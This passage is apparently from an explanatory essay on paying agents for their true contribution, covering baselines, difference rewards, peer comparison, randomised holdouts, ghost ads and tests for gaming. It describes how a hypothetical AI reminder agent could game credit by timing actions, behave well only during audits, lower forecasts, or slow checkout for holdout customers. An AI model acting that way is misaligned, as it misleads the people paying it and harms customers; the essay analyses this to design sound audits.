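In the model, a principal such as a health department announces a payment rule, and a hospital then chooses which patients to treat so as to maximise its expected pay. The principal knows some facts about every patient and sees the outcome of every treated patient. Treatment costs the hospital nothing, so only the payment rule influences its choices. A rule's *regret* is how much more patients would benefit from the best possible choices than from the hospital's choices.

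### Averages and totals

Wang and colleagues compare three rules:

- *Average treated outcome* pays the average outcome of the treated patients.
- *Average effect on the treated* subtracts each treated patient's estimated baseline from their outcome, and pays the average of the differences.
- *Total treatment effect* subtracts the same baselines but pays the sum of the differences.

Suppose a hospital could operate on any of four patients.

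| Patient | Chance of survival without surgery | With surgery | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |

The best choice is to operate on B, C and D, which saves one life on average. A hospital rewarded for its average treated outcome operates only on A, because operating on anyone else would lower its average. The regret is 1.02 lives. On scales without a lower limit, such as earnings, the regret can be arbitrarily large.

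If the hospital is paid for the average effect on the treated, it operates only on B. C would gain almost as much, but treating C would lower the average from 0.50 to 0.45. The hospital therefore treats too few people, but it now has no reason to harm anyone, so the regret can't exceed the total benefit that treatment could bring.

If the hospital is paid for total treatment effect, it operates on B, C and D, and the regret is zero. If it had time for only two operations, it would choose B and C, which is also right. The result requires the baseline estimate to be *unbiased*, meaning correct on average for each kind of patient.

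Wang and colleagues also prove that the principal must estimate the baseline. Any rule whose expected pay doesn't depend on how untreated patients would fare has unlimited regret, unless it leads the hospital to treat nobody. But the principal doesn't need to know how well the treatment works, and it can estimate the baseline from untreated patients elsewhere if they resemble the hospital's own. The Yahoo researchers' proposal to credit purchases by relative lift also paid for contribution and required a baseline estimate.

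### Ranking hospitals that treat different patients

Health departments often use such scores to rank hospitals, and total treatment effect can rank them badly. In this example, hospital A is better for every patient.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution per severely ill patient | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Contribution per mildly ill patient | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Severely ill patients | 20 | 160 |
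| Mildly ill patients | 80 | 40 |
| Total contribution | 14 | 34 |
| Average contribution | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Average if half the patients were severely ill | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Hospital B has a higher total because it has more patients, and a higher average because a larger share of them have an illness that surgery helps a lot. To correct for both, Wang and colleagues choose a reference population, here half severe and half mild. They weight each patient by the share of patients with that severity in the reference population divided by the share in the hospital, then divide the weighted total by the hospital's number of patients. Hospital A's severe patients get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and its mild patients get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

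Positive weights don't change whether treating a patient raises the hospital's score, so the hospital still treats everyone who would benefit. This holds only if the hospital can treat as many people as it likes. With limited operating time, hospital A would choose a severe patient over a mild one who would gain up to four times as much. The comparison also assumes that an untreated patient does equally well whichever hospital turned them away.

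### When the agent knows more

Paying the reminder agent by total treatment effect removes the bad incentive if the shop knows each day's baseline, but not if it knows only the average baseline of 0.105 purchases a day.

| Subtracted for each reminder | Pay for ten busy-day reminders | Pay for ten quiet-day reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.20 | 1.50 |
| The average baseline | 5.15 | 0.45 |
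| That day's true baseline | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the average takes 1.05 credits from both strategies, so choosing busy days still earns 4.7 more credits. The average baseline is correct for an agent that picks days at random, which would earn 0.92 credits for causing 0.92 additional purchases. It overpays an agent that uses its forecast to find busy days and underpays one that uses its forecast to cause more purchases.

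The payment rule can even discourage an agent from sending useful reminders. Suppose the agent can send any number of reminders at a cost of 0.05 each. A quiet-day reminder is worth sending because it adds 0.10 purchases. But the agent earns 0.15 − 0.105 − 0.05 = −0.005 for sending it, so it sends none on quiet days. It sends one on every busy day, when reminders aren't worth their cost.

The shop can improve matters without perfect information. In the example with ten free reminders, it might identify some of the busy days and give them a baseline of 0.60, then give the remaining days a baseline equal to their average.

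| Busy days the shop can identify | Agent's pay | Agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3.06 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent uses its reminders first on the busy days the shop missed and then on quiet days, so all of its unearned credit comes from the shop's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues set a limit on the damage. Let X be the facts both sides know and U the agent's private information, and define γ as the average gap between their baseline estimates:

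γ = E[ | E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(0) | X, U] | ]

When the hospital is paid by total treatment effect, the regret per patient is at most 2γ. Its pay can overstate the benefit of the treatments it chose by at most γ and understate the benefit of the best treatments by at most γ. The hospital chose treatments that paid at least as well as the best ones, so the true benefits can differ by at most 2γ. Comparing the two sets of choices patient by patient lowers the limit to γ, because each patient's gap then counts only once.

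The regret can be close to γ. Suppose treatment raises half of all patients from a health score of −10 to 0 and lowers the other half from 10 to 1. The principal can't tell the two groups apart, so it uses the average baseline, which is 0. The hospital then earns nothing for treating a patient it would help and 1 for treating a patient it would harm, so it treats only the second group. Patients lose 4.5 points on average, whereas they would gain 5 if the hospital treated only the first group. The regret is therefore 9.5, and γ is 10.

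For the shop, γ is 0.099 purchases a day, or 9.9 over 100 days. Reminders could add at most 9.2 purchases in that time, so the shop learns nothing from the limit. The limit is useful only where private information makes little difference to the baseline.

The shop would do even worse if it estimated the baseline from days when the agent sent no reminder. If the agent sends reminders on all ten busy days, only quiet days remain, so the shop estimates a baseline of 0.05 and the agent's pay rises from 5.15 to 5.70. The people of Murcia made the same mistake when they judged prayer against the early days of dry spells. Wang and colleagues can still limit the regret here, but they need a stronger assumption about how much the private information matters, because the agent's choices now also affect the baseline.

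### Horses and stroke patients

Wang and colleagues applied all three rules to the horses with colic and to 7,264 patients from a trial of stroke treatments. The stroke patients had received either aspirin alone or aspirin with a high dose of heparin, and their outcomes were scored from −4 to 3. For both groups, Wang and colleagues treated a fitted model's estimates as the truth. The table converts their results for horses into lives, based on the roughly 255 horses left after they excluded those that had been put down.

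| Payment rule | Horses operated on | Horses' lives saved | Patients given heparin | Change in average stroke score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | 49 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.000 |
| Average effect on the treated | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.000 |
| Total effect, all facts known | 62 | 19 | 19% | +0.025 |
| Total effect, one baseline for all | 159 | 13 | 48% | −0.049 |
| Total effect, baselines by age (and sex for people) | 159 | 13 | 50% | −0.064 |

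With a single baseline for all horses, the vet would operate on 97 more horses than necessary and save six fewer. For stroke patients, the same rule did more harm than paying for the average treated outcome, which would have led doctors to give heparin to hardly anyone. Paying for the total encourages an agent to treat many people, which is harmful if the principal's baseline is poor and the treatment doesn't help most of them.

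Adjusting the baseline for stroke patients' age and sex made the problem worse. In a simplified example of how this can happen, a treatment lowers everyone's score by 1, there are equal numbers of four kinds of patient, and only the doctor can tell who is frail.

| Patient | Score if untreated | Pay with one baseline of 7 | Pay with baselines of 4 (older) and 10 (younger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, frail | 2 | −6 | −3 |
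| Older, robust | 6 | −2 | +1 |
| Younger, frail | 7 | −1 | −4 |
| Younger, robust | 13 | +5 | +2 |

With one baseline for all patients, the doctor gains only by treating robust younger patients. Setting a separate baseline for each age group makes robust older patients profitable too, which doubles the number of people harmed, even though the new baselines are more accurate, with an average gap of 2.5 instead of 3. The single baseline was too high for older patients, which happened to offset the doctor's advantage from privately knowing which of them were robust.

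More facts did help eventually. For the stroke patients, regret fell a great deal once the principal knew the most important facts, which were fewer than half of the 20 recorded. For the horses, a few facts were enough, though perhaps only because the dataset was so small. The figures for horses also look too good. Under the rule that pays for average effect on the treated, the one horse chosen goes from almost certain death without treatment to almost certain survival with it, which suggests that the model fits its data too closely.

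### Buying the agent's information

The principal might instead try to learn what the agent knows. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) shows that a principal gains by reducing the information gap, which it can do by paying for information or by letting the agent influence the principal's beliefs. The agent may not want to cooperate. In the model in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (2024), an agent has private information about its costs and can share it before the principal sets the contract. Sharing reduces the agent's *information rent*, the extra pay it gets from knowing more than the principal, but may also make it worthwhile for the agent to do some work it would otherwise refuse.

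The reminder agent faces a similar choice. If it can send unlimited reminders at 0.05 each, it earns 4.65 credits by keeping its forecast secret and working only on busy days, or 4.50 by telling the shop which days are busy and working on the 90 quiet days. The shop could therefore get the forecast by offering a little over 0.15. With a limit of ten reminders, the agent would earn only 0.50 after sharing, so the shop would have to offer more than 4.15.

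### Credit within a team

Researchers who train several agents together use *difference rewards*, which apply the same subtraction to each member of a team. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines agent i's reward as

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Agent i's difference reward is G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ), where G(z) is the team's result and G(z₋ᵢ) is what the result would be without agent i's contribution. The agent can't affect G(z₋ᵢ), so anything that raises its own reward raises the team's result by the same amount. Subtracting G(z₋ᵢ) also removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

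*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that calculating G(z₋ᵢ) requires the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The designer must also define the outcome without the agent, usually by replacing its action with a default such as doing nothing. The choice of fixed default changes how much the agent earns but not how it ranks its options. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an alternative, the *aristocrat utility*, which compares the action with the agent's average action. This works as a training signal but not as pay, because an agent that follows its usual policy earns zero on average, however useful it is.

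Difference rewards may not add up to what the team achieved. If an email and a text message would each have been enough to bring a customer back, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both senders get zero. If the customer needed both, each sender gets full credit and the shop pays twice for one purchase.

An agent can also exploit a careless version of the rule by making itself hard for the team to do without. An engineer who keeps the only copy of a password will look indispensable when the evaluator asks what would happen if the engineer left today. The evaluator should instead ask what would have happened if the engineer had never joined, since a colleague would then have kept the password.

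Difference rewards are easier to calculate for teams of language models, because designers can rerun them. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a "Thinker" reasons about a maths problem and a "Solver" then answers it. The Thinker's credit was the score of the joint answer minus the score the Solver got alone. This beat a shared reward for all four models on the main test of 500 problems, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points, so chance could explain any one of these gains. Results on other tests were mixed. The method also needed extra answer checks, and it couldn't give the Solver the same kind of credit, because without the Solver there is no answer.

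Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that deleting a message also changes what every later agent reads, so comparing results with and without the message measures the effect of an agent's presence rather than the value of what it wrote. They instead replace the message with others the same agent might have written, rerun the rest of the conversation, and compare each version with the average of the others, so that no version can raise the standard used to judge it. With four runs per version, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with those from a separate set of 16 runs, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the credit.

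The variance of this method's error is inversely proportional to the number of reruns at each decision and does not depend directly on the number of agents. Spreading a fixed budget over four times as many decisions therefore quadruples the variance. The reruns are exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next.

Without difference rewards, an agent that shares the team's reward may do too little. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which a model could give up a small reward to look up a danger facing its partner. In one version, the model had to give up 0.45 to secure a team reward of 1.0, so it gained only if its share of the team reward was above 45 per cent. Across versions with different amounts to give up, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra began to look up the danger more than half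 the time when their share was close to the level that theory predicts. Claude Fable 5 looked it up in 98 per cent of the cases where doing so lowered its own reward, although it understood the payoffs. The rule for sharing rewards therefore strongly affects some current models and hardly affects others.

### Pay relative to peers

A principal that can't estimate a baseline may be able to observe one in the results of similar agents facing the same conditions. Economists call this *relative performance evaluation*. For example, an oil company's chief executive might earn a bonus only if the company's shares do better than those of other oil companies, so a rise in the oil price doesn't add to the bonus. About 57 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 use some form of it, according to figures that Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2020) cite in *Relative performance evaluation,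 sabotage, and collusion*.

Subtracting the results of a comparison group can remove an agent's advantage from private information, even if the principal never learns that information. Suppose the shop subtracts the purchases of similar customers who get no reminders. If all customers have the same payday, the comparison group also buys more on busy days, so the shop subtracts 0.60 on a busy day and 0.05 on a quiet one. But if each customer has a different payday, the comparison group averages about 0.105 every day, and the agent's forecast is as profitable as before.

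The comparison group must also go without reminders. If other agents send equally good reminders to those customers on the same days, every agent earns zero on average, however much its reminders help.

Agents can exploit this rule by lowering the standard they are compared against. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* warns that the rule encourages people to sabotage co-workers, agree with them not to work hard, and apply for jobs where their co-workers are inept. The rule also works badly for teams, because helping a colleague raises the standard an agent has to beat.

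Subtracting peers' results removes shared luck but adds the peers' own luck. If every result has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, subtracting the average of m peers leaves a variance of

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (1 + 1/m)

This is less than σ² only if ρ is above 1/(m + 1). For the comparison to reduce noise, the correlation must be above 0.5 with one peer, but only above 0.1 with nine.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

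A principal can also record a forecast before the agent acts and pay for results above it, as many companies do with sales targets. The shop might forecast 10.5 purchases over the next 100 days, pay for every purchase beyond that, and deduct pay if there are fewer.

This amounts to paying for all purchases minus a fixed sum, so the agent again can't gain from knowing which days will be busy. The agent earns the same on average from its reminders as it would if the shop knew every day's true baseline, but the shop only has to forecast the total.

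This rule makes the agent's pay noisy. Total purchases in a 100-day period vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7, while the useful agent adds only 1.0. It would take about 30 periods for the agent's average pay to be two standard errors above zero. If the shop knew each day's baseline and paid only for reminder days, the standard deviation would be 1.1 and about five periods would be enough. A risk-averse agent would want higher pay to accept the noisier rule.

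The agent may still know more about the total than the shop does. If it can choose which periods to work, it will choose those in which the shop's forecast is too low. The shop can prevent this by making the agent commit before it learns anything new. The shop can also wait and base its forecast on the latest information, but this gives the agent more time to influence the forecast.

An agent that can influence the forecast has an incentive to lower it. The simplest way to create this problem is to let the agent write the forecast, as in the festival example, but basing the forecast on past results also creates it. Suppose the agent can send unlimited free reminders, and the shop uses each period's sales as the forecast for the next period but never deducts credits when sales fall. An agent that sends a reminder every day earns 9.2 credits in the first period and nothing after that, although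 it still adds 9.2 purchases each period. If it stops sending reminders every second period, the forecast falls back to 10.5, and the agent earns another 9.2 credits each time it restarts. A forecast based on other shops, or on records from before the agent arrived, would avoid this.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone paying AI agents set the terms before the agent acts and pay only for verified outcomes, since an agent will always claim a bonus that nobody checks. Attribution can meet both of these sensible requirements and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the purchases on busy days are real even when the agent did not cause them.

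### What fund managers get no credit for

Investors face a related problem when they judge fund managers. Shares tend to do better at some times than at others, and public information such as dividend yields can help predict when. A manager who buys more shares at those times may beat the usual benchmarks without knowing anything other investors don't. Ferson and Schadt (1996) argue in *Measuring Fund Strategy and Performance in Changing Economic Conditions* that evaluators should take public information into account, so that managers get no credit for using it.

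The traditional measure of a manager's skill is *alpha*, the return left over after allowing for the fund's exposure to the market:

fund's return = α + β × market's return + error

Both returns are measured above the interest on safe assets, and β is the fund's exposure. The conditional version lets the exposure change with a public signal z, known at the start of the month:

fund's return = α + (b₀ + b₁z) × market's return + error

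Suppose the market's expected return is 2 per cent in months when the signal is high and zero in months when it is low, and the two kinds of month are equally common. A manager with an exposure of 1.5 in high months and 0.5 in low ones earns 1.5 per cent a month on average. A fund with a constant exposure of 1.0 earns 1 per cent. Under the traditional measure, the manager would get credit for most of the 0.5-point difference, but the conditional alpha is zero.

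The client is richer by that 0.5 points, as in the earlier case of the small investor who buys before a price rise. But the manager gets no credit, because the baseline is what the client could have earned by following the public signal without a manager. A manager whose private information predicts the market gets credit, and should, but the reminder agent's private forecast deserves none unless it leads to more purchases. The shop therefore can't adjust only for public information, as the fund industry does, because any remaining gain could come from either the agent's contribution or well-chosen timing.

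*Conditioning Manager Alphas on Economic Information* (Christopherson, Ferson and Glassman, 1996) found that conditional measures predicted the future performance of pension fund managers better than traditional measures did. The pattern was strongest among managers whose past conditional alphas were negative, so the method was better at identifying managers to avoid than managers to hire.

Even with a good baseline, noise remains a serious problem. According to the foreword to a 2004 study by Ferson and Qian, track records are usually too short to separate skill from chance, and an apparent alpha may come from a badly chosen benchmark. If a manager adds 0.2 percentage points a month and the fund's returns vary around the benchmark with a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes 400 months, or more than 33 years, for the average excess return to reach two standard errors.

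## How can an audit separate contribution from timing?

A payer can measure an agent's contribution without knowing what information the agent has. In a *randomised holdout*, the agent decides when to act, and a random draw then blocks some of those actions. For example, the reminder agent could queue each reminder, and the shop could toss a coin to decide whether to send it.

By the time the coin lands, the agent has already used its forecast. If it chose a payday, the customer has just been paid whether the coin shows heads or tails. Sent and withheld reminders therefore fall on busy days equally often, apart from chance. The withheld ones show how often customers buy without a reminder on the kind of day the agent picks. Write D = 1 when the agent chooses to act and Z = 1 when the draw lets the action go ahead. Because the draw is unrelated to Y(0) and Y(1),

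E[Y | D = 1, Z = 1] − E[Y | D = 1, Z = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]

The left-hand side is the purchase rate after sent reminders minus the rate after withheld ones, which the shop can calculate from its own records. The right-hand side is the average contribution on the days the agent chose. The two sides are equal no matter how much better the agent forecasts than the shop. In Murcia, if the church had tossed a coin to determine whether to go ahead each time it decided to pray, people would have seen late days in a dry spell without prayer, which they never did.

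The agent must commit to each reminder before it can learn the result of the draw. It also must not replace a withheld reminder with another form of contact, because the withheld days would no longer show the baseline.

### How many reminders to withhold

Suppose the shop wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real contribution at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If p₁ is the purchase rate with a reminder and p₀ the rate without one, each group needs about

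n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Where the agent sends reminders | Purchase rate if sent | Purchase rate if withheld | Reminders needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy days | 0.62 | 0.60 | 9,300 |
| Quiet days | 0.15 | 0.05 | 140 |

At ten reminders per customer, a 100-day test would need about 1,900 customers for the busy-day agent and 28 for the quiet-day agent. Halving an agent's contribution roughly quadruples the number of reminders the test needs.

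Exposing unearned credit takes much less data than measuring a small contribution. If the shop withheld ten of the busy-day agent's reminders, there would be a more than 80% chance that customers would still make at least five purchases on those days. For an agent that picked days at random, the chance would be about 0.2%. After withholding 100 reminders, the shop would know the baseline to within about 10 percentage points. That would be enough to show that most of the agent's credit was unearned, but not whether each reminder contributed 0.02 purchases or none.

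Withholding useful actions means losing their benefits. The quiet-day test withholds about 140 reminders, which loses the shop about 14 purchases. If it withheld one reminder in ten, it would need about 480 reminders in total instead of 280, but it would withhold only 48 and lose about five purchases. In medicine, withholding treatment may harm someone's health, and doctors can't ethically withhold a treatment they know to work. This ethical objection is weaker when there are more eligible patients than places, since a lottery for the places helps as many people as any other way of filling them.

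### Ads that would have appeared

Advertisers have trouble running this test because they don't fully control who sees an ad. A platform can bar a random group of people from a campaign, but most people, barred or not, might never have seen the ad anyway. If only 3 per cent would have seen it, the experiment needs about 33 times as many people when it compares everyone as when it compares only that 3 per cent, assuming that purchases vary as much among the 3 per cent as among everyone.

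One traditional solution was to show a charity's ad to the group barred from seeing the advertiser's ad, then compare the people who saw each one. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, explain why this fails when software chooses the audience. In their example, the campaign is for Louboutin shoes and the control ad is for a sea turtle charity. The software learns to show the shoe ad to people interested in fashion and the turtle ad to people interested in nature. People interested in fashion buy more Louboutin shoes even without the ad, so the comparison mixes the ad's effect with the effect of the software's targeting.

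A *ghost ad* is a record that the advertiser's ad would have appeared to someone in the barred group. The platform shows that person whatever ad comes next in the auction, which may be a competitor's. This gives the right baseline, since a competitor could also take the space if the advertiser really stopped advertising. But websites sometimes reject an ad after the auction, and the platform can't tell which ghost ads they would have rejected. Google therefore adopted *predicted ghost ads*. Before the real auction, its system runs a simulated one that includes the advertiser's ad, for people in both groups, and records whether the ad wins. The effect on people who see the ad is then

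(average outcome in the ad group − average outcome in the barred group) / share of the ad group who saw the ad

with all three figures covering only people for whom the ad won a simulated auction.

Johnson and his co-authors tested the method in 2014 with an online sports retailer that was *retargeting*, or showing ads to people who had recently looked at its products. Such people are unusually likely to buy and may well do so without seeing an ad. For two weeks, the system predicted that 566,377 people would see the ads, and it randomly withheld them from 30 per cent of those people. The ads raised the number of purchases by 12.0 per cent and the value of sales by 10.8 per cent, both clearly different from zero. But a 12 per cent rise means that about 89 per cent of the purchases after a first ad would have happened without the campaign. If a rule had credited the ads with all those purchases,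 most of the credit would have been unearned.

Only the first predicted ad is comparable between the groups. After that, the ads change what people do, and the software responds. For example, the campaign stopped showing ads to anyone who had bought something, so people whom the ads persuaded to buy then saw fewer ads than similar people in the barred group were due to see. The researchers therefore counted everything from the first predicted ad onwards and did not compare people by the number of ads. They also treat their estimates as lower limits, because someone who deletes their cookies or switches devices may end up in the other group.

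Part of the effect measured during a campaign may be purchases that people would have made later anyway. In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's network, with an average of 4 million people each. The median campaign raised site visits by 17 per cent and conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, by 8 per cent. They also examined whether these gains continued after the campaign or people simply acted earlier. The shop's reminder could likewise move a purchase from Thursday to Tuesday, which a one-day holdout would count as a contribution but a two-week holdout would not.

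### Randomising each bid

Assigning each person to one group for a whole campaign creates another problem for a bidder learning what each ad contributes. Its bids depend on how people responded to earlier ads, so they differ between the two groups after the first ad. Lewis and Wong (2018), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, propose randomizing each bid separately. The bidder sets the amount, then submits the bid with a fixed probability. Submitted and withheld bids therefore follow similar histories of ads and behavior, on average.

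A submitted bid may still lose the auction. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not would again give a biased result, because rivals also bid high for likely buyers. The analyst can instead use the random draw as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a person sees the ad but can affect purchases only in that way. Suppose the bidder wins 40 per cent of the auctions it enters, and people buy after 5.4 per cent of submitted bids and 5.0 per cent of withheld ones. The difference of 0.4 percentage points comes entirely from the 40 per cent of cases in which people saw the ad, so the ad's effect on them is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 percentage point.

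Lewis and Wong's full method first uses the random draws and the kinds of auction to predict how much advertising each person sees, then estimates how purchases respond to the predicted amount. The model also has to capture the rate at which each ad's effect fades.

These estimates are noisier than ordinary correlations, especially when people take a long time to buy. If someone has 100 chances to see an ad before buying, and bids are submitted for half of them on average, that person will get about 50 bids, give or take five. Nearly everyone will then have seen a similar amount of advertising, which leaves little difference to learn from. In that case, it works better to assign each person to a group than to decide each bid separately.

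An auditor can reduce noise by measuring an earlier, more common outcome. In the sports retailer's test, the estimated effect on the number of site visitors was 40 standard errors from zero, compared with 3.45 for sales. But an agent judged on visits could seek out people who browse and never buy. Lewis and Wong suggest using visits to make the estimates more precise and correcting those estimates wherever they clearly conflict with the sales data.

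### Testing occasions the agent would not choose

A holdout measures the contribution only on occasions the agent has chosen. If the busy-day agent's reminders add 0.02 purchases each, the shop still won't know that they would add 0.10 on quiet days. To find that out, it has to randomize reminders on days the agent would have skipped.

A *micro-randomised trial* does this by making a random draw at every decision point, often hundreds of times for the same person. It estimates an *excursion effect*, which *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) defines as the expected difference in the near-term outcome between delivering and withholding a treatment, given that the person is available and their recent history. Researchers mostly use these trials to study health apps, where the treatment is often a phone message.

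Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, normally sends a notification at 11 AM each day asking users to fill in a diary. An observational study, *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction*, found that people were much more likely to use the app in the hour after the notification. This could have been partly because some people like to fill in a diary at that time of day.

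*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) tested notifications at 8 PM, when use of the app naturally peaks. An agent seeking credit for app use would choose the same hour. The researchers chose it because people were willing to spend time on the app then and might also be about to drink. Each evening for 30 days, each of 350 new users had a 60 per cent chance of being sent a notification. The notification made them 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour (95 per cent confidence interval 2.91 to 4.25). So even at the busiest time of day, notifications caused about 71 per cent of the openings in the hour after they were sent, and the rest would have happened anyway.

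The trial's estimated effect was 20 per cent smaller for people who had opened the app at the same time the evening before, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

More openings did not clearly lead to longer use. Bell and colleagues gave another 121 people the usual morning notification and 98 people none. The three groups did not differ significantly in how soon people stopped using the app. The researchers recruited far fewer than the 2,000 participants they had planned for, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Testing whether notifications increase app openings also does not show whether they help people drink less.

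Researchers are still extending the method. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) uses a version that compares several treatments at each decision point. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) shows how to calculate the sample size for such a trial when the outcome is yes or no.

### When people affect one another

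All these designs assume that acting on one occasion doesn't change the outcome on another. Suppose the shop has 60 coats left and would sell them all without reminders. It sends reminders to a random half of its customers, who buy 40 of the coats and leave 20 for the other half. An audit comparing the two halves would conclude that the reminders caused 20 additional sales, when they caused none.

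A *switchback test* avoids this by turning the action on and off for the whole market at once. The shop might send reminders to all its customers in some weeks and to none in others, choosing the weeks at random, and compare total sales. Ride-hailing companies use such tests because their passengers share the same drivers, so a discount for some passengers can mean a longer wait for the rest.

The sample size is now the number of periods, so a 14-week test has 14 observations however many customers the shop has. Effects can also carry over, as when a reminder on Sunday leads to a purchase on Monday, after the switch. The shop can ignore the first day or two of each period, or use longer periods, but either choice leaves it with less data. A switchback would not detect the coat problem if customers would have bought the same coats a month later, since the weeks with reminders would take sales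 from the weeks without them.

Some cloud-seeding trials use a holdout. Seeders release particles such as silver iodide into clouds to produce more rain or snow. This works only in suitable clouds, if at all, and those clouds tend to produce rain anyway. If researchers compared seeded storms with other days, they would therefore credit seeding with rain that the forecasters had only predicted. In a randomised trial, forecasters first declare a storm suitable, and then a random draw, such as opening a sealed envelope, determines whether it is seeded. The unseeded storms therefore looked just as promising to the forecasters as the seeded ones.

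A season may bring only a few suitable storms, and rainfall varies greatly between them, so these trials can take many years. Seeding material may also drift into a neighbouring comparison area, which makes the effect look smaller. If the aircraft flies whether or not it is carrying real seeding material, and the crew isn't told which, they can't choose clouds differently for the seeded flights.

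### Agents that know about the audit

An agent can pass an occasional audit by behaving well while it is being tested. If the shop withholds reminders only in March, the agent can send its March reminders on quiet days and return to busy days in April. The March result would be accurate, but the shop couldn't use it to judge the rest of the year. The shop can prevent this by always withholding a small share of reminders.

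Testing alone does not remove the incentive to send reminders on busy days. If the shop withholds 5 per cent of reminders but still assigns credit by attribution, a busy-day reminder earns 0.59 credits on average and a quiet-day one 0.14. The shop has to use the test results when it assigns credit, for example by subtracting the purchase rate on days when reminders were withheld from the credit for each reminder it sends.

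Once pay depends on the holdout, the agent has a reason to make things worse for customers whose reminders the shop withholds. An agent that also controlled the shop's website could slow down checkout for those customers to make its reminders look more effective. The shop should therefore hide from the agent which customers are in the holdout, at least until the shop has recorded the outcome.

### Looking for suspicious timing

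Auditors often have only past records to work with, and actions that cluster just before good outcomes are not enough to show that an agent predicted those outcomes rather than caused them. The busy-day agent's records show purchases after 62 per cent of its reminders, compared with 5 per cent of days without one, but an agent whose reminders were extremely persuasive would have similar records. Honest agents that time their actions well can also look guilty. In the clinic example, a caller who rings forgetful patients and a caller who rings reliable ones might both make all their calls the evening before an appointment.

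Actions that cluster around something that matters only to the credit rule, such as a deadline, are stronger evidence that an agent is timing them to get credit. Courty and Marschke, in a chapter of the book edited by Heckman and colleagues, report that job-training centres closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner when the trainees finished training in the last three months of the programme year. They also cite a 1990 study by Beth Asch, which found that US navy recruiters with year-end quotas shifted their effort over the year. This kind of evidence can show that a rule affected timing, but not how much of the credit was unearned. An agent that knows about the check can also disguise its timing. If the reminder agent moved three of its ten reminders to quiet days, it would still earn 4.79 of a possible 6.2 credits.

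A *placebo outcome* is one that the agent could not have affected, such as purchases made before a reminder went out or purchases at an unrelated shop. If an analysis finds that the agent affected it, the analysis must be wrong. If the reminder agent's customers also spend more at the bakery on days with reminders, the agent is probably sending reminders on paydays. Johnson and his co-authors used this check to validate their experiment. In the 30 days before the campaign, the two groups of shoppers showed no significant difference in visits, purchases or spending, which suggested that the system was recording ghost ads correctly.

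Even a poor record of the suspected cause can serve as a placebo outcome. Suppose the shop can identify five of a customer's ten busy days. If it excludes those five, the agent's reminders still seem to raise the purchase rate from 0.05 to 0.62, because the remaining reminders all fall on the five busy days the shop missed. But half of the agent's reminders fall on the days the shop can identify, although these are only 5 per cent of all days. This mismatch reveals that something is wrong with the estimate, even though the record is of little use for correcting it.

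A clean result is less informative, because the placebo outcome may not respond to whatever the agent is predicting. For example, the bakery check would miss an agent that predicted when its customers were about to run out of printer ink.

### Testing whether a measure gets worse

If people game a reward, the measure that determines it should become a poorer guide to the true goal. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) uses this idea to test for gaming, by comparing how closely the measure follows the goal before and after the organisation starts rewarding it. A weaker relationship afterwards is a sign of gaming, even if the researcher can't see what people are doing.

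Suppose the true contributions of job-training centres have a standard deviation of 1, and the measure adds unrelated noise with the same standard deviation. The table shows the correlation between the measure and the contributions in four cases.

| What happens once the measure is rewarded | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.71 |
| Centres inflate the measure by varying amounts (standard deviation 1) | 0.58 |
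| Every centre inflates the measure by the same amount | 0.71 |
| Nobody games, and the centres' contributions become half as spread out | 0.45 |

The test detects uneven gaming but misses gaming that is the same everywhere. It can also give a false alarm if the reward works and the weaker centres catch up with the stronger ones. The auditor needs a separate measure of the true goal for both periods, which for the shop would mean already knowing the reminders' contribution.

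Courty and Marschke applied the test to the job-training programme's switch to three-month results and found some evidence of distortion. Sloof and van Praag (2015), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, call this evidence weak. They applied the same test to American companies that began paying executives according to *economic value added*, roughly profit minus the cost of the capital used to earn it. To allow for changes in the economy, they compared these companies with others over the same period. They concluded that the measure was distorted and led executives to game it. However, companies choose whether to adopt such a scheme, and the comparison may not fully account for their reasons.

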